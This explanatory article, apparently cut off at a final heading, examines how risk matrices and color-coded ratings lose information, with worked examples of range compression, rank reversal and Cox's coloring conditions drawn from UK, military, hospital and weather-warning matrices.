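# Risk matrices and color-coded ratings: what they lose when they summarize technical risk

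## What is a risk matrix, and what does its color stand for?

A risk matrix is a grid for sorting risks. One axis has categories of likelihood and the other has categories of severity. Each cell has a rating, which may be a word such as "low" or "high", a number, a color, or a combination of these. When the cells are colored, people often call the grid a heat map. An assessor judges how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, finds the matching cell, and reads off the rating.

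The two axes follow a common definition of risk in safety engineering: the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards. ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in organizations, defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects.

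An influential early version of the grid appeared in 1984 in MIL-STD-882B, a US Department of Defense standard on system safety. The standard covers defense equipment from development through use to disposal, and AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the current revision, E, to September 2023. Hospitals use the format almost universally, at least in England. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) describes a survey sent to 160 English hospitals. Of the 100 that replied, 99 used a five-by-five matrix. Companies use matrices to fill in their risk registers, lists of risks with a priority, an owner and a plan for each. The British government plots national emergencies on a matrix, and local bodies copy the layout. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), for example, uses the national likelihood bands and four ratings from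 Low to Critical. Health officials also assess threats by impact and likelihood in UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026).

Some AI developers use the same two axes, likelihood and severity, in their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they will manage serious risks from their most capable models. Cohere (2025), which builds language models for businesses, assesses both for each potential harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that adds a third factor, how easily people can detect the hazard, and multiplies all three to get a score from 1 to 64. Other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rate a model mainly by its dangerous abilities.

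### Building a five-by-five matrix

The 2023 edition of the UK's National Risk Register, the public version of a classified government assessment, uses five likelihood bands, scored from 1 to 5: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Each percentage is the chance that the event happens at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts such as terrorism. The top band starts as low as 25% because all the risks in the assessment are fairly unlikely.

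The register also divides severity into bands. For deaths, the bands are 1–8, 9–40, 41–200, 201–1,000 and more than 1,000. There are parallel bands for casualties and for economic cost, which runs from millions of pounds at score 1 to tens of billions at score 5. Officials score seven dimensions of impact and combine them into one number, but deaths alone are enough to show the method.

That makes 25 cells, and somebody has to color them. All 99 English hospitals multiplied the two scores, so that the cells ran from 1 to 25, and then cut that range into colored bands. Suppose a designer does the same with the register's bands, and makes scores of 1 to 4 green, 5 to 12 yellow and 15 to 25 red. (The cut-offs are invented for the example.)

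| Severity (deaths) | 1: below 0.2% | 2: 0.2–1% | 3: 1–5% | 4: 5–25% | 5: above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: over 1,000 | 5 yellow | 10 yellow | 15 red | 20 red | 25 red |
| 4: 201–1,000 | 4 green | 8 yellow | 12 yellow | 16 red | 20 red |
| 3: 41–200 | 3 green | 6 yellow | 9 yellow | 12 yellow | 15 red |
| 2: 9–40 | 2 green | 4 green | 6 yellow | 8 yellow | 10 yellow |
| 1: 1–8 | 1 green | 2 green | 3 green | 4 green | 5 yellow |

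Engineers assessing a fictional fuel depot near a town put the chance of a major explosion in the next five years at 3% and expect about 100 deaths if it happens. The 3% falls in likelihood band 3 and the 100 deaths fall in severity band 3, so the score is 9 and the depot is rated yellow.

A different designer could have made almost all of these choices differently. For example, a committee set the probability limits of the bands in MIL-STD-882, according to conference slides from the NDIA, a US defense industry association. The figure of one in a million came from munitions work, where it had seemed unachievable. The committee had too few levels for each to cover a factor of ten, so the "remote" band in revision D stretched from one in a thousand to one in a million.

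The color cut-offs vary just as much. The 99 hospitals used the same grid size and the same multiplication but had 28 different matrices. Twenty-three hospitals used three colors, 70 used four and six used five. A score that is yellow in one hospital can therefore be a different color in another. Jensen and colleagues colored their own example in a more principled way. They drew curves of constant likelihood times severity through the grid, colored the cells below one curve green and those above a higher curve red, and gave any cell that a curve crossed the color of its larger part.

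Not everyone multiplies the likelihood and severity scores. According to Jensen and colleagues, multiplying assumes that the categories rise in even steps, while adding suits scales on which each category is about ten times the one below. Each UK band is roughly five times the one below, so adding would fit the UK bands better. The table above multiplies because readers are most likely to meet that method. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, reproduces a US Army matrix that weights severity at 0.6 and likelihood at 0.4, with no reason given for either figure. Wall's formula multiplies the weighted scores, but the numbers in the cells are their sums. The three red cells have scores of 3.8, 4.0 and 4.4, a difference that the color hides.

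MIL-STD-882E uses a lookup table instead of arithmetic. The assessor combines a severity category and a probability level into a code, and the table assigns each code a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low (U.S. Air Force, 2014). In the table that the NDIA presents, code 3D means marginal severity and remote probability, and its risk level is Medium. A program needs formal approval to use a different matrix.

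### Ordinal scales and expected loss

The scores on the axes form ordinal scales, which give the order of the steps but not the distances between them, like first, second and third place in a race. On the UK likelihood scale, a score of 2 means a likelihood of 0.2–1% and a score of 4 means 5–25%, so doubling the score from 2 to 4 multiplies the likelihood by 25.

To judge whether a matrix sorts risks well, critics need something to compare it with, and the usual yardstick is expected loss:

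expected loss = probability of the harm × size of the harm if it happens

For the fuel depot, the expected loss is 0.03 × 100, or 3 deaths over five years. This is the average over many depots like this one, most of which would have no explosion. Expected loss puts very different risks on one scale that shows how far apart they are, so a risk of 6 expected deaths is twice a risk of 3.

Expected loss is not the only sensible measure of risk. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 50% chance of 20 deaths both have an expected loss of 10 deaths, but a government may reasonably work harder to prevent the larger disaster, which could overwhelm its hospitals. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick's well-known definition describes risk with three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what is the outcome? Wall makes the argument more generally by adding a fourth question, which is how the decision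 maker feels about the outcome.

Wall then gives an example in which an official must decide whether earthquake damage over the next 20 years is worth doing anything about. A simulation gives the full distribution of possible costs. Wall assigns the official a reference point, the cost above which an outcome feels like a loss, and weights losses more heavily than gains. With a reference point of 20, the expected payoff is negative (about −8.4), and the official should look for ways to reduce the risk. With the same earthquakes and probabilities but a reference point above about 27.8, the expected payoff is positive, and the official would see no significant risk.

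A color therefore combines an estimate of how likely and how bad a harm is with somebody's view of what is tolerable. Jensen and colleagues report that in workplace safety, green generally means that an organization can accept the risk, red means that it cannot, and yellow means that it should first reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and then decide. A reader can tell from a red cell in the table above that the likelihood and severity scores are fairly high, whoever chose the colors, so Wall's claim that colors and scores are meaningless unless the decision maker sets them seems too strong. But the reader cannot separate the estimate from the tolerance, and two organizations may have good reasons to color the same estimate differently.

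### Ranking, triggering action and telling people

Organizations use the same grid for three purposes, each with different requirements. The most obvious is ranking. A safety manager with forty hazards and money to fix ten wants to know which ten to fix. Ziosi and colleagues list ranking among the purposes of risk management, since it helps an organization decide where its resources go. The manager needs only the right order, so the names of the ratings hardly matter.

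A rating can also trigger an action. The chipmaker NVIDIA gives each AI model a risk score from MR1 to MR5, which determines who must review it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), engineering teams document the test results at the lowest level, the head of the business unit must approve the model at MR4, and an independent committee must approve it at MR5. NVIDIA puts all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, at MR5 and does not let ordinary safeguards lower the initial score. For this purpose, the line between MR4 and MR5 should fall where independent review becomes necessary, and the order of models within MR5 doesn't matter. Several specialists cited by Jensen and colleagues advise against using the band alone to decide whether a risk is tolerable, because the team that fills in the matrix may not know the costs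 and benefits of reducing the risk.

Risk matrices are also used to tell nonexperts what the assessors found, but readers can easily misunderstand the words, as the 2026 edition of the UK register shows. It gives the band from 5% to 25% a score of 4, "High". BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article for people who plan for business disruption, therefore describes a pandemic and a failure of the water supply as having a high likelihood of occurring. British intelligence analysts' verbal scale calls the same band "highly unlikely", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* uses that phrase for a cyberattack on data centers. Both articles follow official wording, yet a reader of the first would prepare for something probable, while a reader of the second might not prepare at all.

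A matrix can work well for one of these purposes and badly for another. Because the register's risks are all fairly unlikely, "high" may be an adequate label for ranking a 10% chance among them, but a poor description of that chance for someone who has never seen the scale.

### A lossy summary

A risk rating is lossy, the term engineers use for data compression when nobody can rebuild the original from the compressed file, as with most photographs on the web. Many different findings lead to the same rating, so a reader who has only the rating cannot work back to the findings. Eleven of the 25 cells in the table above are yellow, so "yellow" does not identify the depot's cell. Even a reader who knew the cell would know only that the chance is between 1% and 5% and the number of deaths is between 41 and 200.

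The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts a pandemic and the loss of drinking water in the same cell, with a likelihood of 5–25% and a catastrophic impact. The cell alone doesn't give enough information to plan for either. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill and health services are under pressure for several years. The water scenario may require tankers, bottled water and perhaps the evacuation of an area.

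Much of the information is lost before anyone looks at the matrix. British officials reduce the many ways an emergency could unfold to one "reasonable worst-case scenario", and seven kinds of impact to one score. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that the position of some sensitive risks on the matrix is an average over several separate risks. Assessors also record how confident they are, and the 2023 register shows this as lines around the dot on each risk's own page, but the combined matrix shows only a number in a cell. The matrix also omits the assessment period, which is two years for a terrorist attack and five for a flood. If the danger is constant over time, a 10% chance over two years is about 5% a year and a 10% chance over five years is about 2%, so the two risks can share a column even though the attack is more than twice as likely in any given year.

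A summary has to leave things out, and a minister with 95 national risks to consider cannot read every assessment in full, so these omissions are not defects in themselves. They become a problem when a reader needs the missing information. Range compression means giving the same rating to risks of very different size, a problem that the risk analyst Tony Cox examined mathematically in 2008. Rank reversal means giving the smaller of two risks the higher rating. False precision means making a rating look more exact than the underlying judgment supports, as when two rough guesses are multiplied to give a score of 12.

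## How different can two risks be and still get the same color?

The fuel depot, with an expected loss of 3 deaths, shares a cell with every risk that has a likelihood of 1–5% and a death toll of 41–200. The smallest risk in that cell is a 1% chance of 41 deaths, an expected loss of 0.41. The largest is a 5% chance of 200 deaths, an expected loss of 10. The largest is 24 times the smallest, but both score 9. Because the UK bands grow about fivefold on both axes, two risks in one inner cell can differ by a factor of up to about 25.

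This is range compression, and it gets worse when one color covers several cells. The yellow cells in the table include a 0.2% chance of 41 deaths, with an expected loss of 0.08 deaths, and a 5% chance of 1,000 deaths, with an expected loss of 50, about 600 times as large. At the edge of a color, though, a tiny difference can change the rating. An accident that would kill 500 people is yellow at a likelihood of 4.9% and red at 5.1%, although its expected loss rises only from 24.5 to 25.5 deaths.

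Even the factor of 600 leaves out the bands at the ends of the scales, which have no outer limit. "Below 0.2%" includes both one-in-a-thousand and one-in-a-billion events, and "over 1,000 deaths" includes both 1,100 deaths and a million. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary in the petroleum magazine JPT of a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, gives an oil-industry example. If the top category starts at $20 million, a loss just above that line gets the same severity score as a loss of $50 billion, which is about 2,500 times as large and roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout.

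The Cabinet Office uses wide, non-linear bands so that very different risks fit on one matrix. If it had cut likelihood into five equal bands of 20 percentage points, nearly every national emergency would land in the lowest band, and a 0.1% chance would look the same as a 19% chance. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives the example of a scale from 0 to 100, which would need 1,000 levels in steps of 0.1 but only about four on a logarithmic scale, where each level is a fixed multiple of the one below. The fivefold bands are therefore a sensible compromise for likelihood. The bands for economic cost in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) are wider, each ten times the one below. Combined with the likelihood bands, they allow two risks in the same cell to differ 50-fold in expected cost.

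How much this matters depends on what the rating is for. If an organization treats every yellow risk the same way, for example by reviewing it once a year, it doesn't need to know which yellow risk is largest. The lost detail matters when somebody has to choose among risks with the same rating. The 2025 register puts eight risks in the middle cell of its grid, including poor air quality, an outbreak of African swine fever, a regional power failure, and the loss of all fixed and mobile communications. A planner with money to prepare for only one of the eight would need information from outside the matrix to choose.

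### How many pairs of risks can colors put in order?

Tony Cox writes in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

A 3×3 grid helps show why such figures are so low, although the result is specific to that grid and separate from Cox's 10%. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 and are divided into three equal bands, which makes nine cells. The left column and bottom row are green (five cells), the top right cell is red, and the other three are yellow. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the management blog Eight to Late, explains that this is the only three-color scheme for a 3×3 grid that meets Cox's conditions for consistency, one of which is that every red risk must be larger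 than every green one.

In this grid the expected loss of a green risk is anywhere from 0 to 0.33, that of a yellow risk from 0.11 to 0.67, and that of a red risk from 0.44 to 1. The green and red ranges don't overlap, so a red risk is always larger than a green one. The yellow range overlaps both of the others. Colors therefore settle the order of two risks only when one is red and the other is green. If every combination of likelihood and severity is equally common, the chance of drawing such a pair is

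2 × 5/9 × 1/9 = 10/81, or 12.3%.

The 2 is there because either of the two risks can be the red one.

In another 43% of pairs, both risks have the same color, so a reader can only guess which is larger. In the remaining 44%, one risk is yellow and the other is green or red. The colors put most of these pairs in the right order but don't show which are exceptions. Cox's standard is strict because it gives no credit for a comparison that is probably right, so his figure doesn't mean that matrices get more than 90% of comparisons wrong.

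The calculation also assumes that hazards are spread evenly over the grid, which real hazards rarely are. A company with mostly trivial hazards and a few potential disasters would have more red-green pairs than calculated, so the colors would be more useful to it. They would be less useful to a company whose hazards are mostly yellow.

Much of the information loss in this example comes from the coloring and could easily be avoided by showing each risk's cell next to its color. A reader who can see the cell can work out the smallest and largest expected loss it allows. The center cell runs from 0.11 to 0.44 and the top right cell from 0.44 to 1, so a risk in the top right cell always has the larger expected loss, although "yellow" and "red" alone would not guarantee that. Readers can rank 32% of random pairs with certainty from the cells, compared with 12.3% from the colors alone.

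### Measuring the loss in bits

Information theory offers a second way to measure what a rating leaves out. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a share p of all items gets each rating, the average information per rating is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over all the ratings. Three colors carry the most information when assessors use them equally often, and then H is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A grid of 25 equally used cells carries 4.64 bits. The five-by-five table for the depot has 8 green, 11 yellow and 6 red cells, so with the risks spread evenly over the grid its colors would carry 1.54 bits, a third of what the cells carry.

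Uneven use lowers the figure further. If 80% of items are amber, 10% are red and 10% are green, a rating carries only 0.92 bits of information on average, less than the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. With that split, the safety manager who has forty hazards and can fix only ten would see 4 red, 32 amber and 4 green. The colors identify the four red hazards but don't help the manager choose the other six from the 32 amber ones.

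Some colors give more information than the average, and others give less. In this example, learning that a hazard is amber gives the manager 0.32 bits, because amber was the likely answer anyway, while learning that it is red gives 3.3 bits. A smoke alarm that stays silent all year also gives very little information on an average day, but it is still useful. A low average is a bad sign when the job is to rank many items, but much less so when the job is to pick out a few that need attention.

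The number of bits also doesn't measure the size of the risks or the accuracy of the ratings. The formula gives the same result whether the risks in the red cell differ by a factor of two or a thousand, and an assessor who assigned colors by rolling a die would score close to the full 1.58 bits.

### Do assessors crowd into the middle?

Several writers on risk report that people avoid the ends of a scale, a habit known as centering bias. According to Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, Douglas Hubbard, author of *The Failure of Risk Management*, found that 75% of all responses on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If people used all five levels equally, those two would account for 40%. In the paper that JPT summarizes, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel also list centering bias among the known flaws of risk matrices.

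If assessors do this on both axes independently, 56% of all risks end up in four of the 25 cells. In the depot table, three of those four cells are yellow. The choice between 3 and 4 then matters a great deal, as Eight to Late points out. A risk with severity 4 is yellow if the assessor scores its likelihood as 3 and red if the score is 4.

"The middle" is slightly misleading, though, since a preference for 3 and 4 leans toward the upper half of the scale. *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases* (Smith, 2009), a statistical study of matrices from industry, found that likelihood ratings were drawn toward the center, while severity ratings were systematically too high.

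Public registers show a similar concentration. In the UK Government's 2026 matrix, 49 of the 73 entries (67%) have an impact score of 3 or 4, and 29 of those 49 have a 3. In the local matrix from Staffordshire Prepared, 39 of the 64 entries (61%) have a 3 or 4.

These counts are weak evidence of bias, because a register can have many middling scores without it. The national register includes only risks that would have a substantial impact on the whole country, which removes most of the low scores. Few risks are catastrophic, and averaging some sensitive risks also pulls scores toward the middle. To show that assessors are avoiding the extremes, a researcher would need to compare their scores with measured frequencies and losses, which are scarce for rare disasters.

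The concentration of scores also removes relatively little information. The 2026 impact scores carry 1.96 bits, against a maximum of 2.32 for five levels. Reducing 25 cells to three colors loses far more. Concentration matters most when the scale already has few levels, as in the example with 80% amber.

Krisper mentions two ways to counter the habit, though neither improves the assessor's knowledge. A scale with an even number of levels has no neutral middle, so assessors have to lean one way or the other. A designer can also add a level beyond the current extreme, hoping that people who avoid the new top level will start to use the old one.

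### What more levels can and cannot do

If three levels are too coarse, the natural response is to use five or ten, so the table below repeats the calculation for larger grids, again with equal bands, three colors and randomly drawn risks. According to Eight to Late, Cox's conditions allow only one coloring of the 4×4 grid. They allow two for the 5×5 grid, and the table uses the one that Krisper shows.

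| Grid | Green / yellow / red cells | Pairs that the colors put in order for certain | Pairs that the cells put in order for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 5 / 3 / 1 | 12.3% | 32.1% |
| 4×4 | 7 / 5 / 4 | 21.9% | 45.3% |
| 5×5 | 17 / 5 / 3 | 16.3% | 53.8% |

A finer grid steadily helps readers who can see the cells, but it is of little use if the summary still reports only three colors. For readers who see only the colors, the share rises from 3×3 to 4×4 and then falls at 5×5, because 17 of the 25 cells in this 5×5 scheme are green.

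More colors or narrower bands would help in principle. The UK band of 5–25% could be split into 5–11% and 11–25%. If the register split all its inner bands this way on both axes, two risks in the same inner cell could differ by a factor of at most about 5 instead of 25. Each split can add at most one bit of information per axis.

But the extra bit is useful only if the assessor can tell which half a risk belongs in. If a risk is equally likely to belong in either half, an assessor who always picks correctly adds a full bit. One who is right 90% of the time adds 0.53 bits, one who is right 75% of the time adds 0.19, and one who guesses adds nothing. The grid looks equally detailed in all four cases. Few engineers could say with confidence whether the chance of an event that has never happened, such as the explosion of this particular depot, is 8% or 14%.

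The difficulty is greater when the levels are words. Krisper asks how a "very low chance" differs from a "remote chance", and a scale with ten verbal levels would need several pairs this close in meaning. Two assessors who agreed completely about a hazard could easily choose different words for it. Finer bands also add boundaries, so a small change in an estimate is more likely to move a risk into a different band, though each move means less.

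A rating also loses the assessor's uncertainty, and adding levels to the scale does not restore it. One assessor may be fairly sure that a likelihood is between 2% and 4%, while another may think it could be anywhere from 0.5% to 15%. On the UK scale, both estimates could be rated 3, which means 1–5%. As Krisper describes it, the band replaces the assessor's own range, widening a narrow range and cutting off a wide one. Narrower bands cut off more of the wide range.

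Extra levels work well where measurement supports them. Krisper gives the example of European energy labels, which originally graded appliances from A to G. As appliances became more efficient, regulators added A+, A++ and A+++, and later returned to A to G. Manufacturers can measure power consumption, so the extra grades marked real differences. Krisper would prefer a label that gives the consumption in watts, which would never have needed new grades.

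Extra levels are also useful at the open end of a severity scale. Assessors who can't tell an 8% chance from a 14% chance can usually tell an accident that might kill 2,000 people from a pandemic that might kill 200,000. Splitting the "over 1,000 deaths" band at 10,000 and 100,000 would separate those two, and would be much easier for assessors than splitting the bands in the middle.

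## When does a matrix rate the smaller risk higher?

In the five-by-five table for the fuel depot, a 24% chance of an accident that kills 8 people scores 4 and is green. A 0.3% chance of an accident that kills 50 people scores 6 and is yellow. The expected losses are 1.92 and 0.15 deaths, so the table rates the smaller risk higher, an error called rank reversal. The green risk is about 13 times as large as the yellow one, and a manager who worked down the list by color would deal with them in the wrong order.

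A matrix can rate the smaller risk higher because the borders between its cells don't follow curves of equal risk. On a graph with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, both from 0 to 1, the points with an expected loss of 0.2 form a curve that drops steeply and then flattens out, passing through (0.2, 1), (0.4, 0.5) and (1, 0.2). The borders are all vertical or horizontal, so curves like this cut across them, and the ranges of expected loss in neighboring cells overlap.

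The evenly divided 3×3 grid, with its green left column and bottom row and its one red cell at the top right, has the same problem. A risk with a likelihood of 0.95 and a severity of 0.32 falls in the bottom row and is green, with an expected loss of 0.304. A risk whose likelihood and severity are both 0.35 falls in the center cell and is yellow, even though its expected loss of 0.1225 is only about 40% as large.

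If hazards are spread evenly over this grid, such reversals are rare, affecting only about 1.1% of random pairs. They become a serious problem when hazards cluster in the parts of the grid where reversals happen, or when the scales are less tidy than these.

Adding a third factor does not help. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, compares two imaginary bioterrorism agents on accessibility, transmissibility and virulence. Each factor has a value from 1 to 6, where 3 and 4 count as medium and 5 and 6 as high. Agent A has values of 3, 3 and 6, so it rates medium, medium, high. Agent B has three 4s and rates medium throughout. A looks worse, but if the factors multiply, A comes to 54 and B to 64. (Rozell's article prints 36 for A, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

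### Two fuel leaks under a military standard

Cox's example of a reversal, which Krisper retells, uses a grid from an earlier revision of the US military standard on system safety, *MIL-STD-882C*:

| Frequency | Negligible | Marginal | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | MEDIUM | HIGH | HIGH | HIGH |
| Probable | LOW | MEDIUM | HIGH | HIGH |
| Occasional | LOW | MEDIUM | HIGH | HIGH |
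| Remote | LOW | LOW | MEDIUM | HIGH |
| Improbable | LOW | LOW | LOW | MEDIUM |

One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both leaks are arguably "frequent", the top likelihood category. An ounce of fuel does negligible damage, so the first leak is rated MEDIUM. Ten pounds does at least marginal damage, so the second is rated HIGH. But the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. Under this grid, the smaller weekly loss goes to the Service Acquisition Executive for a decision, while the larger one goes to a less senior official.

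The reversal here comes mainly from range compression on the frequency axis alone, rather than from curved risk lines. The top frequency category has no upper limit, so 840 leaks a week and one leak a week get the same frequency rating, while the severity scale does reflect the difference in size.

There are two fair defenses of the standard. First, an assessor could treat the small leak as one continuing spill of 52.5 pounds a week, which would raise its severity and probably make it HIGH too. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page for defense projects, warns about the general problem of "accident splitting", in which an assessor defines one safety issue as several separate accidents and so makes each look smaller. Second, pounds of fuel may be the wrong measure of harm. The large leak is 160 times the size of one small leak. If it does more than 840 times the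 damage, for example because a pool of fuel can catch fire and a few drops can't, the matrix ranks the two leaks correctly.

Krisper has a second example, in which the reversal depends on multiplying scores. A car leaks half a liter of oil every week, and a plane leaks 100 liters every six months. The car therefore loses 26 liters a year (Krisper's figure of about 100 is too high), and the plane loses 200. But on Krisper's four-point scales, the car scores 6 (2 for impact times 3 for frequency) and the plane scores only 4 (4 times 1). The reversal also depends on how the assessor classifies "twice a year", which lies between the yearly and monthly categories. Choosing "monthly" would give the plane an 8 and rank it above the car.

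### Cox's three conditions

Since some overlap is unavoidable, Cox asked what a matrix could still guarantee, and set out three conditions. The blog Eight to Late gives them in full:

- **Weak consistency.** Every red risk is larger than every green risk.
- **Betweenness.** A line that slopes upward from a green cell to a red cell must pass through a cell of another color on the way, so that a small increase in likelihood and severity cannot turn a green risk red.
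- **Consistent coloring.** Ideally, equal risks would have equal colors. The curves make that impossible, so Cox requires it only at the extremes. A cell is red if its curves of equal risk also run through other red cells but through no green ones, and green in the opposite case. Cells with both kinds of curve, and cells that lie between red and green, get an intermediate color.

Two lemmas follow from weak consistency alone. The first is that a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell lies to the left of a red cell, with the border between them at a likelihood of 1/3. At a severity of 0.5, the expected loss on the border is 0.167. A point with a likelihood of 0.33 and a severity of 0.6 is green and has an expected loss of 0.198. A point with a likelihood of 0.34 and a severity of 0.4 is red and has an expected loss of 0.136. The green risk is larger, which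 breaks weak consistency. The same thing happens at any shared edge, because the curve of equal expected loss through a point on the edge slopes downward and crosses it, leaving part of the green cell above the curve and part of the red cell below.

The second lemma is that no red cell can be in the left column or the bottom row if the bottom left cell is green. The left column includes likelihoods down to zero, so a red cell there would contain arbitrarily small risks. For example, a likelihood of 0.001 and a severity of 0.9 give an expected loss of 0.0009. The green bottom left cell contains larger risks, such as 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The same argument applies to the bottom row with the axes swapped.

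Together the lemmas mean that two colors are never enough, since something has to separate the red from the green.

Cox's theorem adds the other two conditions. In a matrix that meets all three, every cell in the left column and bottom row is green, and no cell in the second column or second row is red. Roughly, the edge cells must be green under consistent coloring and betweenness because a curve of very low risk runs through the corner cell and every other cell along those two edges without touching red. The second column and row can't contain red because a red cell there would touch a green edge cell, which the first lemma rules out.

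This allows only one way to color a 3×3 grid with three colors. Five cells are green, and only the top right cell is far enough from the left and bottom edges to be red. Two of the remaining three cells share a side with the red cell, so they can't be green. The center cell meets the red cell only at a corner, but it can't be green either, because a line through that corner would then pass directly from green to red, so all three cells must be yellow.

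The conditions guarantee only that a red risk is larger than a green one. The grid that rates a risk of 0.1225 above one of 0.304 satisfies all of them. The conditions can also force a coloring that few safety managers would accept. On evenly divided axes, a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome falls in the left column, so it has to be green.

### How real matrices compare

The *MIL-STD-882C* grid above passes the first lemma, since no HIGH cell shares an edge with a LOW one. It fails Cox's theorem in four cells. The frequent-negligible and improbable-catastrophic corners are MEDIUM, but the theorem requires the lowest rating there. The theorem also allows no HIGH cells in the second column or the second row from the bottom, and the grid has one in each. The grid also breaks betweenness in three places. For example, a remote, marginal hazard is LOW, and a hazard one step higher on both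 axes is HIGH.

The standard describes its matrices as examples that don't suit every program. It includes an alternative that gives each of the 20 cells its own number from 1 to 20. According to the standard, multiplying scores produces ties, such as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4, which hide information needed for setting priorities. The alternative removes the ties between cells but not the overlap in risk, and the standard describes its numbers as assigned "somewhat arbitrarily".

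Def Stan 00-56 Issue 2, an older British defense standard that the UK Ministry of Defence reproduces, also departs from Cox's theorem. It has four classes, from A, the most serious, to D. It puts a frequent accident with negligible effects in class B and a catastrophic one with an "incredible" likelihood in class C, though both are on edges of the matrix that the theorem would put in the lowest class. The paper on oil and gas summarized in JPT found that most of the petroleum papers it examined had assigned colors inconsistently, and that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. According to the consultancy Primatech, process safety, which deals with fires, explosions and leaks at industrial plants, has no industry or government standard for matrices, so companies design their own by intuition.

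Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, point out that the UK Met Office's weather warning matrix has yellow cells in its bottom row, which is for the least likely events. Severe weather is always at least "unlikely", so anyone applying the matrix literally would keep a yellow warning in force every day. In practice, forecasters avoid this by requiring some small positive likelihood before they issue a warning.

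Taggart and Wilke, of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, also describe a different kind of reversal, which can occur when each severity category is rated separately. Suppose "possible" starts at 10% and a forecaster gives each category its own probability. Forecast A has a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. All three are "unlikely", so there is no warning. Forecast B has an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, and it triggers a yellow warning. Yet the chance of at least moderate rain is 27% in A and 11% in B.

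The fault is that forecast A's danger is split over three columns, much as accident splitting divides one hazard into several. The proposed remedy is to define the columns as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The forecaster marks one cell in each column and issues the highest warning among them. Forecast A then has a 27% chance of "moderate or worse" and gets at least a yellow warning. The colors must also never become less serious as likelihood or severity rises. Under these rules, the warning never drops when a forecast becomes more severe or more certain. This fully solves the problem of split categories, but the matrix can still rank two different hazards in the wrong order by expected loss.

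### Worse than guessing

Cox found that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more severe hazards tend to be less likely. The simplest case is a 2×2 grid with both axes divided at 0.5. A risk high on both axes is rated high, a risk low on both is rated low, and the other two cells are rated medium.

Now suppose that every hazard lies on the line p = 0.75 − c, where p is the likelihood and c the severity. The expected loss is

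p × c = c(0.75 − c),

which is largest in the middle of the line, at c = 0.375, and falls toward both ends. The middle stretch, with c between 0.25 and 0.5, is in the low cell, and its expected losses run from 0.125 to 0.141. The two ends are in the medium cells, and their expected losses are all below 0.125. Every medium risk is therefore smaller than every low risk. Someone who tossed a coin would get half of these comparisons right, and someone who used the ratings would get none.

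The result depends heavily on the coloring. The 3×3 grid that meets Cox's conditions correctly ranks any two hazards of different colors on this kind of line. Its green cells run along the edges, so they cover the ends of the line, where the expected loss is smallest, and the yellow and red cells cover the middle. The grid rates smaller risks higher when the hazards follow a more sharply bent curve, such as one through (0.32, 0.95), (0.35, 0.35) and (0.95, 0.32). The two end points are green with an expected loss of 0.304, while the middle point is yellow with an expected loss of only 0.1225.

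Negative correlation between likelihood and severity is common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, argue that risk management itself produces it, because organizations work hardest to make the most serious harms rare. Rozell finds it typical of terrorism assessments, where the least likely attacks would do the most damage. The way people compile risk registers probably adds to it. People seldom record hazards that are both unlikely and trivial, and an activity that is likely to cause a catastrophe rarely lasts long enough to have a register, so most recorded hazards range from likely but minor to unlikely but severe.

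Vatanpour and colleagues tested this concern on real data, which few others have done. They took 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusion in Canada, with frequencies from 1987 to 1996, and placed them on a matrix with tenfold steps. The matrix did not rate any smaller risk above a larger one, even though the correlation between frequency and severity, −0.81, was strong enough for that to happen. The two yellow infections, Epstein-Barr virus and cytomegalovirus, had calculated risks of 90 and 40, and the largest green risk was 3. A reversal appeared only after the researchers added four hypothetical points from a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these were yellow, although their risks of 0.21 and 0.5 were well below that of the green TT virus.

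This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test covered only twelve infections, and only two of them were yellow. The researchers also gave every infection in a severity category the same round value, such as 100 for "low", so the test could not detect reversals caused by differences within a category. It does show that negative correlation alone is not enough to make a matrix fail, because the hazards also have to fall where the colors are wrong.

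### Is expected loss a fair test?

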